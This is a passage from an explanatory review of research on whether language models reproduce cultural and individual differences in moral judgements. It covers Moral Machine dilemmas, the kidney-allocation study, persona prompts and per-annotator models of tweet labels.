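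Farid and colleagues then had another model classify the explanations that Qwen3.5-27B gave for its answers. The most common kind of reasoning was utilitarian in every language except Hindi, where it was about duty. So the stated reasons stayed much the same across languages, although the answers varied considerably. These explanations, like people's, don't necessarily show how the model reached its answers.

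Prompting a model in a country's language can't distinguish that country from others that share the language. Eriksson and colleagues had an unusually clean test of this, because people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic survey. None of the four models predicted the differences between the two countries, whether the prompts were in English or Arabic. Using local languages for 16 societies improved the estimates slightly, but they still differed too little between societies.

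A model whose moral evaluations vary more between languages does not necessarily reflect cultural differences better. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that one multilingual model's moral evaluations changed with the language of the prompt, but the changes did not reproduce the differences between countries found in international surveys.

Models can also give answers that people like while losing the variety. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people from 14 language–culture pairs to write the moral of a story, and had GPT-4o and Gemini do the same. Human judges preferred the models' morals, which were similar in meaning to the human ones, but these varied much less between languages. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages, according to *Lessons Without Borders?*

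### A panel of simulated residents

Naming a country or changing the language of the prompt gives a language model no data on what people there think. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to adjust the model's answers with statistics from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values. The method leaves the model itself unchanged and requires no moral judgements from the country concerned.

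A language model gives each possible answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely it is to choose one over the other, much as in the Bradley–Terry rule. Suppose a model's score for sparing a young person is 2.0 higher than for sparing an elderly one, which gives an 88% probability of sparing the young person. The method changes this difference in four steps:

1. The program asks the same question of four simulated residents, each a prompt based on the survey: one young, one middle-aged, one older and one representing the whole country. If their score differences are 1.4, 1.0, 0.2 and 1.0, the average is 0.9, which gives 71%.
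2. It searches near this average for an adjustment that none of the four residents would strongly object to. A loss to one resident counts for more than an equal gain to another.
3. It runs the search twice and keeps less of the adjustment the more the two runs differ. If they differ by 0.1, it keeps 78% of their average adjustment. If they differ by 0.4, it keeps 2%. The runs tend to differ more when the residents disagree.
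4. After 50 questions about a country, it starts pulling each new score towards a running average of its earlier scores for that country.

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested seven openly available models on 310 MultiTP dilemmas from each of 20 countries. They measured the distance between each model's preferences on six contrasts, such as young against old, and the average preferences of the country's Moral Machine visitors. The method reduced this distance by 10% to 24% for six of the models, including Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5, and by 3% for the smallest, a version of Gemma 4. Describing the country's values in one prompt reduced Phi-4's distance only from 0.454 to 0.452, while the full method reduced it to 0.346.

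Most of this gain came from averaging the four residents and from the running average, and almost none came from the disagreement among the residents. When the researchers switched off the search, which also removed the check for disagreement, results improved very slightly on all seven models. On the two models where they compared the alternatives directly, a plain average of the residents with the same running average did slightly better than the full method.

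The improvement from the running average is questionable. By the last dilemma, the average makes up 93% of the score, and it mixes all six contrasts, so a choice between young and old gets nearly the same score as one between humans and pets. Language models often express extreme preferences, so moving all their preferences towards the middle can reduce the distance from human averages without any knowledge of the country. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards less extreme decisions. When they gave the program another country's survey profile, the distance increased by at most 0.003 on one model and about 0.02 on another, so the method makes only modest use of the country it is supposed to represent.

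The target is always a country's average, and the four residents are summaries of survey groups. Dao-Sy and colleagues warn against using the method to infer a person's values from their nationality, and recommend relying on a user's own stated preferences where available.

### One answer where people disagree

A model can match people's average moral preferences and still understate how much they disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier Moral Machine tests in which larger models favoured the same groups as people did, but almost always gave the same answer when people were divided.

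In the kidney task, language models' answers varied less than people's. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues presented the study, *Who Gets the Kidney?*, in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3. In one experiment, each model judged 14 pairs of patients 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers. Among the eight models for which the study reports this share, it ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

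The models also tended to decide by one trait. On the 28 pairs from Freedman and colleagues' experiment, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People as a group also gave age the most weight, but could favour a healthy older patient over a younger heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

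These priorities could change with how the questions were asked. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Describing patient B before patient A changed which patient Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured in 36% of the 14 pairs, but changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers. A test that uses only one layout may therefore measure the effect of that layout as much as the model's moral preferences.

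The researchers next added the option of flipping a coin, which people had chosen often. The models almost never used it. They also expressed little indecision when the third option was instead that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the patients were too similar, or that more information was needed.

Comparing 60 answers from one model with answers from many people is open to the objection that a single person who saw the same pair 60 times would also mostly repeat themselves. A model that always picks the same patient could therefore be a realistic imitation of one person. *Who Gets the Kidney?* argues that the comparison is still fair because one deployed system may answer everyone's questions, so its answers should be checked against the range of opinion. That is right for a model meant to represent a population, but a model of one person is wrong to always pick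 the same patient only where that person is undecided.

Training on human answers helped up to a point. The researchers trained four smaller open models on the first 30 choices of each of 132 people and tested them on the last 10. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When the answers included coin flips, the trained models learned to express indecision, but they matched how often people were undecided better than which cases people were undecided about. More than 60% of the models' undecided answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person was undecided.

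### Describing a person by group

A language model asked to imitate one person usually gets a short description of them, called a persona. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, tested 14 personas on 10,000 crash dilemmas with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which date from 2023 and 2024. The personas came in opposing pairs, such as a man and a woman, or a conservative and a progressive. For each persona the researchers calculated the average effects of nine features, and they measured how far apart the two personas in a pair were:

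distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²]

Here a₁ is the effect of the first feature for one persona and b₁ is its effect for the opposing one. If the two personas' effects differ by 0.4 for social status, by 0.2 for age and by nothing for the other features, the distance is √(0.16 + 0.04) ≈ 0.45.

Personas generally produced larger differences in the models' answers than the same traits did among the Moral Machine's visitors. Politics had the largest effect. Conservative and progressive visitors gave similar answers, but GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. The conservative persona favoured high-status characters, while the progressive one favoured low-status characters. No group of visitors in the comparison showed this reversal.

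Adding a persona often made the match with people worse. Without a persona, GPT-4o's average effects were 0.85 away from those of all visitors. With a persona, the distance from the corresponding group was smaller than 0.85 in six cases and larger in eight, and it was largest for the progressive persona, at 1.16. GPT-3.5 improved with 13 of the 14 personas, but its match without a persona was poorer than GPT-4o's.

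Some models exaggerated differences between political groups, while others understated differences between countries. This may be because people write much more about how conservatives and progressives disagree than about how Algerians and Saudis do. Models don't always exaggerate political differences, though. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports that an earlier GPT-3.5 model gave right-leaning answers to a moral questionnaire even when simulating self-described liberals.

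Kim, Kwon and colleagues compared personas with the averages of real groups, so the errors they found are errors in group averages. Correcting those averages would still not produce a model of an individual, because a visitor's politics, age and income hardly predicted their answers.

### Learning from one person's own answers

The alternative is to show the model some of the person's earlier answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that language models given a few of a participant's choices as examples did not recover that participant's preferences. Keswani and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on participants' pooled answers. It also predicted individuals poorly, but it had no separate component for each person.

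Ren, Mitchell and Roughan added such a component in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026). They used 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators, with three to eight sets of labels per tweet. For each of five moral values, an annotator could say that a tweet expressed the virtue (such as care), the corresponding vice (harm), or neither. The annotators often disagreed, especially about authority, loyalty and purity.

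The researchers used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to give each tweet a score for each of the three labels. A simple version of the program then adjusts the three scores for each annotator by adding a separate number to each. If a tweet scores 1.0 for care, 0.2 for harm and 1.2 for neither, the program predicts "neither" before any adjustment. For an annotator whose only adjustment is +0.5 on care, the care score rises to 1.5 and the prediction changes to "care". The more flexible version has 771 numbers per annotator for each moral value, so it can learn that someone reads particular kinds of tweet differently from other people.

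| Version | Accuracy on individual annotators' labels (macro F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Same prediction for every annotator | 62.6 |
| Three numbers per annotator | 66.8 |
| 771 numbers per annotator | 72.8 |

This is good evidence that much of the disagreement was predictable rather than random. Predictions improved most for authority and purity, where the annotators had agreed least. But replacing the simple version's learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator used each label worked about as well. The simple version's gain may therefore reflect only that some people are quicker than others to see morality in a tweet.

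Some of the larger gain might also come from the tweets' topics. Some groups of annotators had no tweets in common, so a component for one annotator could partly reflect how people label tweets about a particular subject. Testing the annotators on a new subject would help separate the effect of topic from each annotator's own way of labelling.

Ren and colleagues also averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to guess a tweet's combined label. The most flexible version was the worst at this task, and did substantially worse than the version without individual components. It was still the best at predicting individual annotators, but a researcher who had tested only combined labels would have rejected it.

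The annotators judged which values a tweet expressed, rather than what is right. Each labelled about 5,000 tweets on average, whereas a Moral Machine session collects 13 answers. The method has no component for a new person until that person supplies labels, and Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' backgrounds from which to guess one. They cite other research in which models of individual annotators improved mainly by learning each person's own habits, rather than patterns shared by people of the same age, sex or background. If moral choices work the same way, a few dozen of a person's own answers could predict that person's other choices better than any description of the person, but testing this would require comparing both methods on the same people's held-out choices.
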